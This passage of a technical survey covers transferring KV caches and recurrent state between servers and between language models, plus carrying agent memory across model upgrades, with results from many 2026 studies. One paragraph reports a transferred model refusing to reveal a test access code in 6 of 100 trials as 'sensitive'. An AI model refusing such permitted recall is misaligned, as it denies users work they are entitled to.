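where $S(n)$ is the size of the whole state in bytes for $n$ tokens, $R$ the speed of the link in bits per second and $T(n)$ the time to prefill $n$ tokens on the receiving machine. The term $t_o$ is the time to pack the state, unpack it and assemble the cache, which *RISK-KV* (2026) includes in its own formula for recovery time. If that overhead is small, the condition becomes

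$$R > \frac{8S(n)}{T(n)}$$

For Maya's prompt, the break-even speed is about 4.3 Gbit/s. A slower receiving chip lowers it because recomputing takes longer. Recomputing suits short prompts in this model because the 48 MiB of recurrent state must be sent whatever the prompt's length. With the same assumed prefill rate and a 10 Gbit/s link, sending is faster only for prompts longer than about 700 tokens.

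*Pallas* (Ding, Liu and Xu, 2026) compares copying the cache with recomputing it on a much slower link. It studies phone networks in which the model runs on a server at the base station, so a user who moves into the next cell leaves the cache behind. With Qwen3-32B and 300 Mbit/s between stations, copying the cache for 4,000 tokens took 29.1 seconds and recomputing it took 2.1 seconds. The link would have had to be about 14 times faster for copying to be quicker. Recomputing the first part of the cache and copying the rest took 2.06 seconds, barely less than recomputing everything, because little of the cache could cross the link in that time.

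Ling and colleagues use the same condition to decide what to send in a network that spans continents. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 KV heads of width 128, so its cache takes 128 KiB per token. At their measured prefill rate, the break-even network speed is about 12 Gbit/s. Networks within a region are usually faster than this but public internet links between regions are not, so KVCompass copies caches within a region and sends prompts between regions, where an idle machine in the receiving region recomputes the cache.

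These transfers are for popular prefixes that many users share. For an ordinary request, a third option is to send the request to the machine that already has the cache. This adds a network round trip, so the cached part has to be long enough to make up for the delay. Ling and colleagues measured 160 milliseconds each way between their American and European machines. At 0.085 milliseconds saved per cached token, a match has to cover nearly 3,800 tokens to offset the 320-millisecond round trip.

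Ling and colleagues tested KVCompass on 14 graphics cards in the United States, Europe and Asia. Throughput fell by 4% when they turned off the copying and recomputing of popular caches, by 10% when they turned off reuse between regions, and by 34% when the system ignored how busy each machine was. Where the system sent requests mattered more than how much cache it reused. Some competing schemes reused more tokens than KVCompass but were slower because they sent too many requests to the same few machines. The results for 64 machines come from a simulator, and Ling and colleagues did not measure how far it departs from the testbed.

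### Inside and between data centres

Networks inside a data centre are fast enough that sending the cache is usually quicker than recomputing it, but the transfer still slows the system. Masood and colleagues ran vLLM on eight AMD MI300X chips, four for prefill and four for decode. They report average transfer overheads of 1.4 times for throughput and 1.9 times for the wait before the first token. Short prompts usually did worse because a short prefill leaves less time for the transfer to overlap with it. Separating the two phases can also waste up to half the memory, since a cache is on the decode side for most of the time it exists. Masood and colleagues are proposing a system that runs both phases on the same chip, so they have an interest in showing that these overheads are large. They also tested only a single server, and operators with hundreds of chips can spread the overhead over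 more requests.

There is less evidence from production, but it also shows that transfer time is not negligible. Yoon and Yu analysed one application in Alibaba's records that ran prefill and decode separately. For each hour of one week, they calculated the ratio of average transfer time to average prefill time, and the median was 1.10. When a transfer takes longer than the prefill, overlapping the two cannot hide all of the transfer time.

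Coding agents make this worse because they send a short tool result at the end of a long history, so the prefill is brief but the cache is huge. In a trace of 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers, the median context, among those that fit Llama-3.1-70B, was 66,700 tokens, and the median new input was 1,100. If the scheduler picks a decode machine that does not already hold the session, the full cache of about 22 GB has to cross the network. Yoon and Yu model four H100 chips with a 400 Gbit/s link each. At full speed, the transfer takes about 0.12 seconds and fits within the 0.18 seconds of prefill. Many operators provide less bandwidth per chip in the upper levels of their networks. At half speed, the transfer takes 0.24 seconds and delays the first token by 67 milliseconds.

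Yoon and Yu modelled that delay from prefill times measured on real chips. They also modelled how often turns would miss the cache, estimating that 7.6% still would if the scheduler always tried to return a session to the same decode machine. They propose an optical network to speed up the transfers, and simulated it with decode machines that receive caches but do no decoding. When sessions mostly stayed on the same decode machine, all the networks they compared performed almost equally well, though the optical one was cheaper.

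Whether internal state can practically be moved between data centres depends largely on the type of model. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) measures how fast a server with eight H200 chips produces internal state during prefill. This rate is the cache size divided by the prefill time, the same quantity as the break-even speed above. The table gives it in Gbit/s for prompts of different lengths. The hybrid models replace most of their full-attention layers with layers whose state stops growing.

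| Model | Type | 1K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | full attention | 4.94 | 32.87 | 59.93 | 47.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | full attention | 4.12 | 22.42 | 33.35 | 21.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 4.13 | 6.28 | 8.25 | 7.47 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 0.82 | 2.85 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Kimi Linear | hybrid | 1.19 | 2.29 | 3.87 | 4.88 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 7.27 | 4.47 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

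A group of 512 such chips would need 3.8 Tbit/s of outgoing capacity for MiniMax-M2.5 at 32,000 tokens, and about 170 Gbit/s for Ring-2.5-1T. A dedicated line between data centres can carry the Ring-2.5-1T traffic, but MiniMax-M2.5 practically requires the sending and receiving servers to be in the same building.

Moonshot and Tsinghua then worked out what this would mean for an internal hybrid model with a trillion weights. At 32,000 tokens, its prefill takes 1.84 seconds and produces 701 MiB of state, which would take about 0.06 seconds to send over their 100 Gbit/s link. They considered 32 fast H200 chips used only for prefill, connected to a cluster of 64 slower H20 chips. The best arrangement sent prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens, about half of all requests, to the fast chips. Sending the resulting caches back used 13 Gbit/s on average. Compared with 96 H20 chips in one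 cluster, throughput was 54% higher and the 90th-percentile time to first token was 64% lower.

However, H200 chips cost more, and at equal cost the gain in throughput was about 15%. All of these gains come from a mathematical model of the two clusters that uses measured cache sizes and prefill times, with an artificial distribution of prompt lengths. They are good evidence that the link would be fast enough on average, but weaker evidence about a real service, where requests arrive in bursts and other traffic shares the link.

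### Moving a reply while it is being written

The transfers described so far take place before the reply begins. If B has to take over in the middle of a reply, the cache keeps growing while A sends it. The usual solution is live migration, a method adapted from moving running virtual machines. A sends the existing cache while it continues to generate, then sends what it has added since, and B takes over once it has the whole cache.

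*Nitsum* (2026) criticises moving a cache between servers as slow. Servers store a cache in many small pages scattered across memory, which uses space efficiently but forces the network to send many fragments. By the time the migration finishes, the load may have changed enough that a different arrangement would be better.

Ding and colleagues combine live migration with recomputing. When the system predicts that a phone will soon switch to another base station, it does the following:

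1. The old station marks the current position in the conversation and sends the text up to that point, which is tiny.
2. The new station prefills this text.
3. Meanwhile the old station continues the reply and sends only the cache entries for the new tokens.
4. When the phone switches, the new station joins the two parts and continues.

This works on a slow link because the new part grows slowly. A 300 Mbit/s link can carry the cache entries for about 140 tokens of Qwen3-32B per second, so it keeps up as long as the model generates tokens more slowly than that.

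With the smaller Qwen3-14B and a 3,000-token context, starting the transfer one second before the switch shortened the interruption from 1.1 seconds to 0.25. Starting four seconds before shortened it little further and left the new station's copy idle for 2.4 seconds. Across three models and links of 100 to 500 Mbit/s, the average interruption was 2.28 to 89.68 times shorter than with methods that start after the switch. The prototype ran on two servers with one graphics card each, and trace-driven simulations covered users who switch repeatedly.

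The simplest alternative is to leave the model running at the old station and forward each token, but the tokens then have to travel further. With three forwarding hops, about 13% of Qwen3-32B's tokens took longer than 100 milliseconds to arrive, up from about 2% with two.

### Whether the copy is exact

Before trying to move state between different models, Villani checked that he could save and restore a single model's state. He used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and gave each 16 contexts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. The next-token scores from the restored state were identical to those from the original in every case.

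The test was small and ran on one graphics card, but it checked the step most likely to go wrong, which is saving every piece of the state. Networks can copy numbers without changing them, but a program that fails to save one piece, such as the buffer of recent inputs or the count of tokens so far, will produce a broken state.

Identical servers also need identical weights, including any adapters. *LiveLoRA* (2026) studies agents whose adapters change while they work. When its experiments kept an old cache after an update, the model's top choice differed from the correct one in 8% to 17% of cases, rising to 35% after 100 updates. The system corrects the cached numbers to fit the new adapter, and the corrected numbers that were checked matched a fresh prefill exactly. Even then, agreement was 100% only when both sides used the same routine to compute the next token. With different routines,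 it fell to between 96.0% and 97.9%. An exact copy of the state therefore gives an exact continuation only if B also does its arithmetic the same way.

B often does not, because the order of the additions varies with the load, and the order affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

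Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last bit, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from thousands of processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The results did change when the chip processed the same row of numbers alone instead of together with 2,047 others. If A is busy and B is quiet, B may therefore continue Maya's reply differently from A, even with a perfect copy of the cache.

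Rebuilding the cache from text introduces another difference, because A added tokens to the cache one at a time as it wrote its part of the reply, while B prefills those tokens all at once. When Villani had a model process 1,024 tokens in eight chunks instead of one, the next-token scores changed by up to 0.125.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured how often rebuilding a model's cache changes the rest of a long answer. Lorup stopped a 14-billion-weight model partway through its answers to 200 difficult science questions. The model then continued each answer once from its original cache and once from a cache rebuilt from exactly the same tokens. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, the two continuations differed in 166 of the 200 cases, while an exact copy of either cache always gave the same continuation as the cache it was copied from. With 32-bit numbers,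 none differed.

Lorup also swapped the caches, giving the original cache to the run that had used the rebuilt one, and vice versa. In all 67 cases tested where the continuations had differed, across two versions of the model, the continuation followed the cache. Sending the cache therefore moves a conversation more faithfully than sending the text, which gives B a valid but often slightly different starting point.

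*Same Request, Different Answer* found the same effect in agents that call tools, where one changed token can lead to a different action and then a different result. Reusing the cache instead of recomputing it changed 37.4% of episodes for a Qwen model with 16-bit weights, and 82.5% with the weights compressed to 4 bits, as people often use on their own computers. Serving the same 4-bit weights through 16-bit routines brought the rate back to about the 16-bit level, so most of the increase came from the routines that compute with compressed weights.

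Changes in the answers don't usually lower accuracy. In Lorup's experiment, 20 answers changed between right and wrong, but overall accuracy differed by only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. *Same Request, Different Answer* also found no detectable net change in accuracy on school mathematics problems. It mentions a vLLM user who reported a fall from about 78% to 60% when cached and recomputed results interacted, but nobody investigated that case systematically. For someone who only wants a good answer, either way of moving the conversation seems fine. The differences are a bigger problem for someone investigating why an agent deleted a file, because, according to *Vosti*, an operator may be unable to reproduce a request without also reproducing the server's load and cache history at the time.

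Operators can remove much of this variation if they accept slower replies. Thinking Machines processed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with the usual routines and in 42 seconds with routines that always add numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, off by default, for SGLang, another widely used serving program.

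Identical results are harder to get across different kinds of chips. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), an earlier method that computes in 32 bits still gives different scores on A100, L40S and H100 chips, though the differences are usually too small to change a token. The paper's routines gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips in every test of the model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplication.

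## Experiments that move internal state between different models

Users and providers often switch models during a conversation. A provider may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or release an update while a long session is still open. The new model normally has to prefill the whole conversation, because the old model's internal state was computed with different weights. Since 2025, researchers have tried to avoid this by copying or translating the state. How well this works depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

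### Equal shapes, different meanings

An attention layer scores each earlier token by multiplying its key by the current token's query vector, number by number, and adding the results. Suppose a model has stored the key (3, 1) for "eggs" and computes the query (1, 0). The score is 3. Suppose a second model is identical except that the two numbers in every key and every query are swapped. Its key for "eggs" is (1, 3), its query is (0, 1), the score is still 3, and the two models give the same replies. But if the second model receives the first model's cache, it multiplies (3, 1) by (0, 1) and gets 1. The software reports no error because the shapes match, but the scores are wrong.

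Swapping the numbers back would repair this cache. A swap is a simple linear map, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and maps of this kind can be learned for real models. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, ran both models of a pair on the same 500 texts. For each part of the target's cache they then calculated the weights

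$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $X$ holds the source model's vectors, $Y$ holds the target's vectors for the same tokens, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Keys also contain a rotation that encodes each token's position. The program removes it before mapping and applies the target's own rotation afterwards.

Qwen3-32B kept 97.6% of its usual accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, when it used a cache translated from Qwen3-14B. Two pairs of Ministral models kept only 44.2% and 41.6%, although they also had matching KV heads. The Ministral figures are inflated because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. The two pairs kept 14.7% and 11.1% of their accuracy above chance.

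### LatentPort: from a 4B model to a 9B model

Heo and colleagues tested only models in which every layer has a KV cache. In *LatentPort* (September 2026), Villani also moved recurrent state, from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors that pass between layers have 2,560 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one, but the saved states have exactly the same shape. For each token, a recurrent layer updates its matrix $S$ like this:

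$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ scales down the old contents. The bracket, where $I$ is the identity matrix, removes part of what the state matrix held under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ there. The factor $\beta_t$ controls how much the layer replaces. The 4B model computes all of these with its own weights, and the 9B model has to continue from the resulting state with different weights.

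In each test, the 4B model read 4,096 tokens of a document. A program translated the model's KV cache with linear maps fitted on 128 other documents, and either translated the recurrent state too or copied it, along with the small buffers of recent inputs. The 9B model loaded the result, received the next token of the document and predicted the 64 tokens after that, without processing the first 4,096 itself. After each prediction, it received the true token even if it had predicted a different one, a procedure called teacher forcing.

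Villani scored the predictions by *log-loss*. If a model gives the true next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in *nats*. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 1/4 gives 1.39, and certainty gives 0, so lower is better. The table shows the average loss per token for two sets of 64 documents.

| Starting point | Books | Web documents |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model that read the text itself | 2.161 | 1.913 |
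| 4B model continuing on its own | 2.307 | 2.042 |
| 9B with no state | 3.246 | 2.842 |
| 9B with translated KV cache only | 3.115 | – |
| 9B with translated KV cache and translated recurrent state | 2.368 | 2.047 |
| 9B with translated KV cache and copied recurrent state | 2.291 | 2.018 |
| The same with a small learned correction | – | 1.989 |
| 9B with another document's full state | 3.316 | 3.178 |

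With only the translated KV cache, the 9B model did little better than with no state. Adding the translated recurrent state lowered the loss by 0.747 nats per token, which roughly doubles the typical probability of the true token. The loss fell for all 64 books. This gain comes from the recurrent matrices and the buffers together, and the experiment did not measure their effects separately.

Copying the recurrent state gave better predictions than translating it, even though the translated state was closer to the one the 9B model would have computed itself (a relative error of 0.50, against 0.67 for the copy). Heo and colleagues found something similar for KV caches. Across 12 model pairs, how closely the translated cache matched the target model's own did not predict how much accuracy the target kept on HellaSwag, a test of completing short passages. Some errors probably fall in directions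 the receiving model hardly uses, while others change what it attends to.

For the final version, Villani therefore trained a correction on the 9B model's predictions. For a matrix $X$ of keys or values, the correction is

$$X' = X + (XB)U^\top$$

where $B$ is fixed and training adjusts $U$. Similar terms adjust the recurrent state and the buffers. Both models stay frozen, and training brings the 9B model's predictions closer to those it makes after reading the text itself. The correction has 434,176 trainable numbers, in addition to about 4.2 million in the KV translator.

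The final loss was 0.076 nats above that of the 9B model that had read the text. To express this as a share of the context's benefit, Villani compared it with the 9B model that started from nothing:

$$\frac{2.842 - 1.989}{2.842 - 1.913} \approx 0.918$$

The transfer recovered 91.8% of the benefit, but the 4B model scores about 86% on the same scale just by continuing on its own. A provider would switch to the 9B model for its better predictions, and the transfer delivered only about 41% of that improvement, or 0.052 nats.

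Villani had also set stricter thresholds in advance for calling the result near-native: a loss within 0.05 nats, 95% of the benefit recovered, and the same most probable token in 90% of positions. The transfer missed all three, with 0.076 nats, 91.8% and 86.4%. He had planned to run a test on 16,000 tokens only if the transfer met them, so he did not run it. His timings leave out the translation step, so they don't establish that the transfer saves time.

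The wrong-document control is the best evidence that the state carries information specific to the document. Villani gave the 9B model the complete state from a different document of equal length, and the loss rose above that of a model with no state. If the transfer had only put the 9B model into a generally useful condition, the state from any document would have worked about as well. Because the control replaces the whole state at once, it can't show which facts were transferred or which part of the state held them.

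### Successive versions of one model

An updated model often has the same architecture and size as its predecessor, so the old cache fits without conversion. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, copied it directly. In their main test, the context contains short records, each pairing a key with a value, and the model must give the value for one key. The table gives the results at 32,000 tokens, or about 2,000 records. The last column is the share of the new model's correct answers that became wrong when it used the old cache.

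| Update | Accuracy with own cache | Accuracy with old model's cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The DeepSeek-V4 result shows how average accuracy can mislead. The old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 of 49 correct ones wrong, so the new model became more accurate overall but less consistent with itself. Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval preserve their answers better. The table fits that explanation, but four updates are too few to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how much the update changed it.

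A cache also carries the effect of instructions. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not trained to follow instructions, usually restated the question when it processed the prompt itself, and scored 0%. When it received the instruction-trained version's cache instead, it scored 91.1% at 2,000 tokens, with its weights unchanged. The copied part of the prompt included an instruction to return only the value, and the base model evidently benefited from the other model's processing of that instruction.

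One way to repair a cache that doesn't transfer well is to recompute part of it. According to *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026), DroidSpeak shares caches among fine-tuned variants of one model and recomputes only the layers that differ most. Activated LoRA avoids the mismatch by design, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). Its adapter doesn't change the state from before its activation, so the adapted model can use the base model's cache for that part. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) compared repairs under the same conditions and found that the repairs that help vary by model, even between two models with 8 billion weights.

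Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, repeated Villani's idea with Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, in both directions, and let the models write their own answers. They translated the KV cache, copied the recurrent state and then adjusted each matrix with two learned ones:

$$\hat S = A S B$$

With the transferred state, Qwen3.8 scored 0.781 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, compared with 0.766 with its own state. It also recalled an access code hidden in 128,000 tokens of text in all 12 trials. With 64,000 tokens, it produced its first token after 0.32 seconds instead of 14.9. Villani had named free generation and a second pair of models as the two most important remaining tests, and the results for this pair are good. However, these two models are even more alike than his, since they have the same size as well as the same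 state shapes.

In the other direction, Qwen3.5 received the adjusted state from Qwen3.8 and refused to reveal the access code in 6 of 100 trials because the code was sensitive. Qwen3.5 never refused with its own state, and Qwen3.8 refused twice in the same test. The transferred state seems to have carried over some of the newer model's caution.

### Models with different shapes or sizes

Copying recurrent states directly stops working when the models' architectures differ. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 36 recurrent layers and Qwen3.8-27B has 48. When Kvedaras and Rasymas copied the states between layers at similar depths, the target model's predictions diverged from its normal ones by 3.90 nats. A trained translator reduced the divergence to 0.06 nats.

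Transfer is harder when the source model has no recurrent state. To transfer from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear, the researchers predicted the input that each recurrent layer would have received for every token, then ran the target's own update rule on those predictions. At first the target recalled the access code in only 9 of 100 trials. It typically found the right place but got only about 60% of the digits right. The researchers then recovered the identity of every token, in effect the original text, from the first layer of the source's cache. When they gave this to the translator as well, recall rose to 99 of 100.

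With transferred state, the target model still answered ordinary questions worse than when it processed the whole prompt itself, scoring 0.526 on CoQA compared with 0.726. Having the target process just the last 5% of the prompt itself raised the score to 0.657.

Translation can also fail when the models differ greatly in size. KV-Lingo, a 2026 method, starts from fitted linear maps and trains them further until the target's predictions match those it makes from its own cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas reproduced it between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and the target recalled every access code in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of KV-Lingo with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the target. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that model scored 80.9% alone, 78.4%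 with a cache from the 8B model and 17.1% with one from the 235B model. Shen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the drop is too large for bias to explain much of it.

Researchers have also begun to work on models from different companies. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns connections between chosen layers of the two models. According to Villani, however, the target model still processes the context to rebuild the cache, which loses part of the intended saving.

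### Hidden vectors as messages between agents

Some researchers use internal state to send messages instead of handing over a whole conversation. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent sends the vectors from its last layer, and a small trained adapter converts them into input for the other agent. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained adapter with a directly calculated rotation. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) aligns entire KV caches between agents. In tests where the receiver had not seen the original input, this method beat text messages in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models.

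A receiver's score may improve for reasons other than the message's content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) examined LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass each other KV caches. In one test, only the sender received a list of made-up names and code words, and the receiver had to answer four-option questions about it. The receiver got 100% right with the proper cache and 23% to 25% with a cache made from an irrelevant list, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

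On ordinary mathematics and science questions, a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as the right one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having some well-formed cache, but the cache's content made almost no difference. The private-list test also detected no transfer of the list's content in the released version of Cache-to-Cache, which connects different models through a trained network.

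Shen and colleagues built similar controls into their own system, PLatour, which adds a large model's hidden vectors to those of a small one while both process the prompt:

$$\tilde h^R = h^R + W h^S$$

Here $h^R$ is the receiver's vector, $h^S$ is the sender's, and training adjusts only $W$. With vectors from Qwen3-235B, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on chemistry questions rose from 41.4% to 69.3%. The large model itself scored 58.0%, so the gain can't have come only from its knowledge. The controls, which included training the small model without a sender, reached up to 66.0%, so having the large model added 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the system scored 8.5 points above the untrained receiver and 0.2 above the best control.

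### Memories trained once and attached later

The trained caches in *Cartridges* have the same problem when the model changes. Training starts from one model's KV cache of a document's first tokens, so the resulting values are specific to that model. A provider that updates the model can retrain the cache from the document. Translating the trained cache might take less compute, but its entries no longer correspond to real tokens, so a translator fitted to ordinary caches may not work on it.

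A lookup memory is a learned table stored outside the model. A small reader component retrieves vectors from the table and adds them to the model's computation. This design can separate the stored material from the reader, which depends on the model. Villani describes work by Li and colleagues (2026) that moves such a table between models. If the reader also fits the new model, both can move unchanged; otherwise, only the reader needs retraining. In Metis, another 2026 system Villani discusses, developers train the memory blocks separately for each model.

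### What short tests on related models can detect

Teacher forcing makes a transfer look more stable than it may be in use. When the 9B model in *LatentPort* made a poor prediction, the next true token corrected it. In free generation, a wrong token stays in the context and influences everything after it. Many tokens in ordinary prose are also easy to predict from the preceding few words, so a model can do well on them even after losing much of the earlier text.

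Tao and colleagues measured this difference for the DeepSeek-V4 update. Copying the cache changed the predictions for ordinary web text by 3.0 after 512 tokens and 3.5 after 32,000, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 100. For looking up records, the change grew from 2.9 to 30.6. Kvedaras and Rasymas found a sharper contrast with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A version that received no recurrent state had an average divergence of 0.078 nats, close to the full transfer's 0.063, but it recalled only 13% of the access codes, compared with 86% for the full transfer.

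*LatentPort* shows that the 9B model can use information from the particular document that the 4B model read. Its 64-token continuations can't show whether the 9B model could still repeat a telephone number from the first page. The recall tests on the two 27B models are better evidence on that question, though only for that pair.

It is also unclear why copying recurrent state works. Villani suggests that related models may use similar coordinates because they share training data or a training recipe, but he did not test this. The failed Ministral pairs show that being in the same family isn't enough, even when the shapes match. An operator would have to test each pair of models in each direction, since the refusals appeared only when state moved from the newer Qwen model to the older one.

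## Experiments that hand one model's written memory to another

Internal state transfers well only between closely related models, but any language model can read written notes. An operator who replaces one model with another can therefore keep the memory store, and the new model can use it from the first request. The new model's answers may still be worse than if it had written the notes itself, because the store lacks whatever the old model left out.

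### One set of histories in four formats

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured this with two open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scripted 48 histories of an agent's work and wrote 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, facts that changed, contradictions, chains of relations and things with several names. The names and answers are random codes, so neither model can know them from training or guess them, and a program can mark the answers by exact match.

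The researchers stored every history in four ways:

- as the full transcript, which the reader processes whole;
- as chunks of about 512 characters, of which a search returns the eight most similar to the question;
- as notes in ordinary language, which a model writes within a limit of 128 KiB per history;
- as records with a fixed schema, in which a model only fills in the values.

The schema requires a deadline to be recorded as "project-A, deadline, value", so there is always a field for it. A model taking notes might write "Project A is due Friday", merge the deadline into a note about something else, or leave it out.

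Qwen and Llama each wrote notes and records for all 48 histories, then answered the questions using their own set and the other model's. The results for each model with its own set are the baseline for judging a swap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the reader received | Llama as reader | Qwen as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71.2 | 91.1 |
| Retrieved chunks | 53.5 | 56.5 |
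| Llama's notes | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama's fixed-schema records | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen's fixed-schema records | 84.5 | 98.8 |

To express the cost of a swap, Goyal and Ray calculate how much of its performance the new reader retains. If $\mathrm{Perf}(A, B)$ is the accuracy of reader $B$ with memory from writer $A$, the retained performance is

$$\mathrm{RPAS}(A \to B) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(A, B) - \text{chance}}{\mathrm{Perf}(B, B) - \text{chance}}$$

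Chance is practically zero here because the answers are random codes. For Qwen reading Llama's notes, the result is

$$\frac{0.3391}{0.4719} \approx 0.72$$

An operator who replaced Llama with Qwen but kept Llama's notes would therefore get 72% of the accuracy that Qwen reaches with its own notes, a loss of 13.3 percentage points. In the other direction, Llama scored 0.4753 with Qwen's notes and 0.3762 with its own, a ratio of about 1.26 and a gain of 9.9 percentage points.

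### Good and bad note-takers

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance when swapped between models. Instead, the notes gained an average of 1.5 points, calculated history by history. The swap had a large effect in each direction, but a 28% loss in one and a 26% gain in the other nearly cancelled out.

The scores in the table seem to depend much more on which model wrote the notes than on whether the same model read them. Qwen's notes led to about 47% correct answers whichever model read them, and Llama's led to 34% or 38%, depending on the reader. In a calibration run with a 160 KiB limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the passages needed for the answers in about 143 KiB, while Llama's kept 64.5% in about 159 KiB.

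Replacing the full transcript with notes lowered Qwen's accuracy more than switching to another model's notes did. Qwen got 91.1% right from the full transcript and 47.2% from its own notes, a drop of 44 points. Using Llama's notes instead lowered its accuracy by another 13 points.

With fixed-schema records, a swap changed accuracy by at most 0.11 points, and both models did better with the records than with the transcript. However, Goyal and Ray took the schema from the fields of their own scripted events, so every fact had a slot. If Maya mentions that her daughter hates having her picture taken, a fixed schema can't store this unless its designer included a slot for that kind of fact.

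### Where the facts went missing

To find out where the answers got lost, Goyal and Ray first bypassed the search by giving the reader the exact notes or chunks relevant to the question. They then gave it the original event instead.

With notes, average accuracy was 41.6%. Supplying the right notes raised it to 45.2%, and supplying the original event raised it to 91.9%, so most of the missing facts were absent from the notes or garbled in them. With chunks, average accuracy was 55.0%, and supplying the right chunks alone raised it to 91.4%. The store held nearly everything, but the search found the needed evidence only about 60% of the time. Goyal and Ray chose a plain search, without a second model to rerank the results, so a better search would probably narrow this gap.

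The trouble with notes doesn't seem to come from models finding each other's wording hard to follow. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

Rewriting can't restore a fact that the notes no longer contain, as the proof about lost information implies. Goyal and Ray tested this by having the new model repair the inherited notes, with a target of 90% of the accuracy it got from its own notes. Neither model reached that target for any of the 48 histories when working from the inherited notes alone. Given the original history, Qwen reached it for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing, so a higher limit might have changed that result.

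This is a good reason to keep the original history, though it means the operator also keeps any data in it that a user might want deleted. The history helps only if the model doing the repair can read all of it.

### Replacing the embedding model

The chunks a system retrieves depend on its embedding model. Goyal and Ray upgraded one such model, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to version 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so an index can mix vectors from the two without the software reporting an error. The same is true of KV caches that have the same shape but come from different models.

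The two versions place the same text at slightly different points. Goyal and Ray measured a cosine similarity of 0.904 between the versions' vectors, where identical vectors would score 1. This gap can change search results because small differences in score determine how chunks rank. Suppose the right chunk would score 0.80 against the new question vector if it had its new vector, but scores 0.75 because it still has its old one. A wrong chunk that scores 0.77 would then rank above it.

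The readers answered 42.6% of questions correctly with the old index. Re-embedding every chunk with the new version raised this by 11.90 points, while re-embedding only half of the chunks raised it by 4.96 points, less than half of the full gain. Re-embedding a whole history cost about 1.3 cents, so an operator with a small store has no reason to stop halfway. For a very large store, it is safer to build the new index alongside the old one and switch when it is complete.

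The size of the loss is specific to this pair of versions. Nothing makes embedding models with unrelated training place the same text at similar points, so mixing their vectors could cause a much larger loss.

### Advice from another model

Agents also store advice from earlier tasks. The fit between the model that writes the memory and the model that reads it seems to matter more for advice than for facts. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B advice from several sources and tested the model on mathematics problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval). The table gives the percentage solved.

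| Source of the advice | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| The 7B model's own attempts | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| A 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Contrast between the 7B model's own attempts | 58.4 | 85.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
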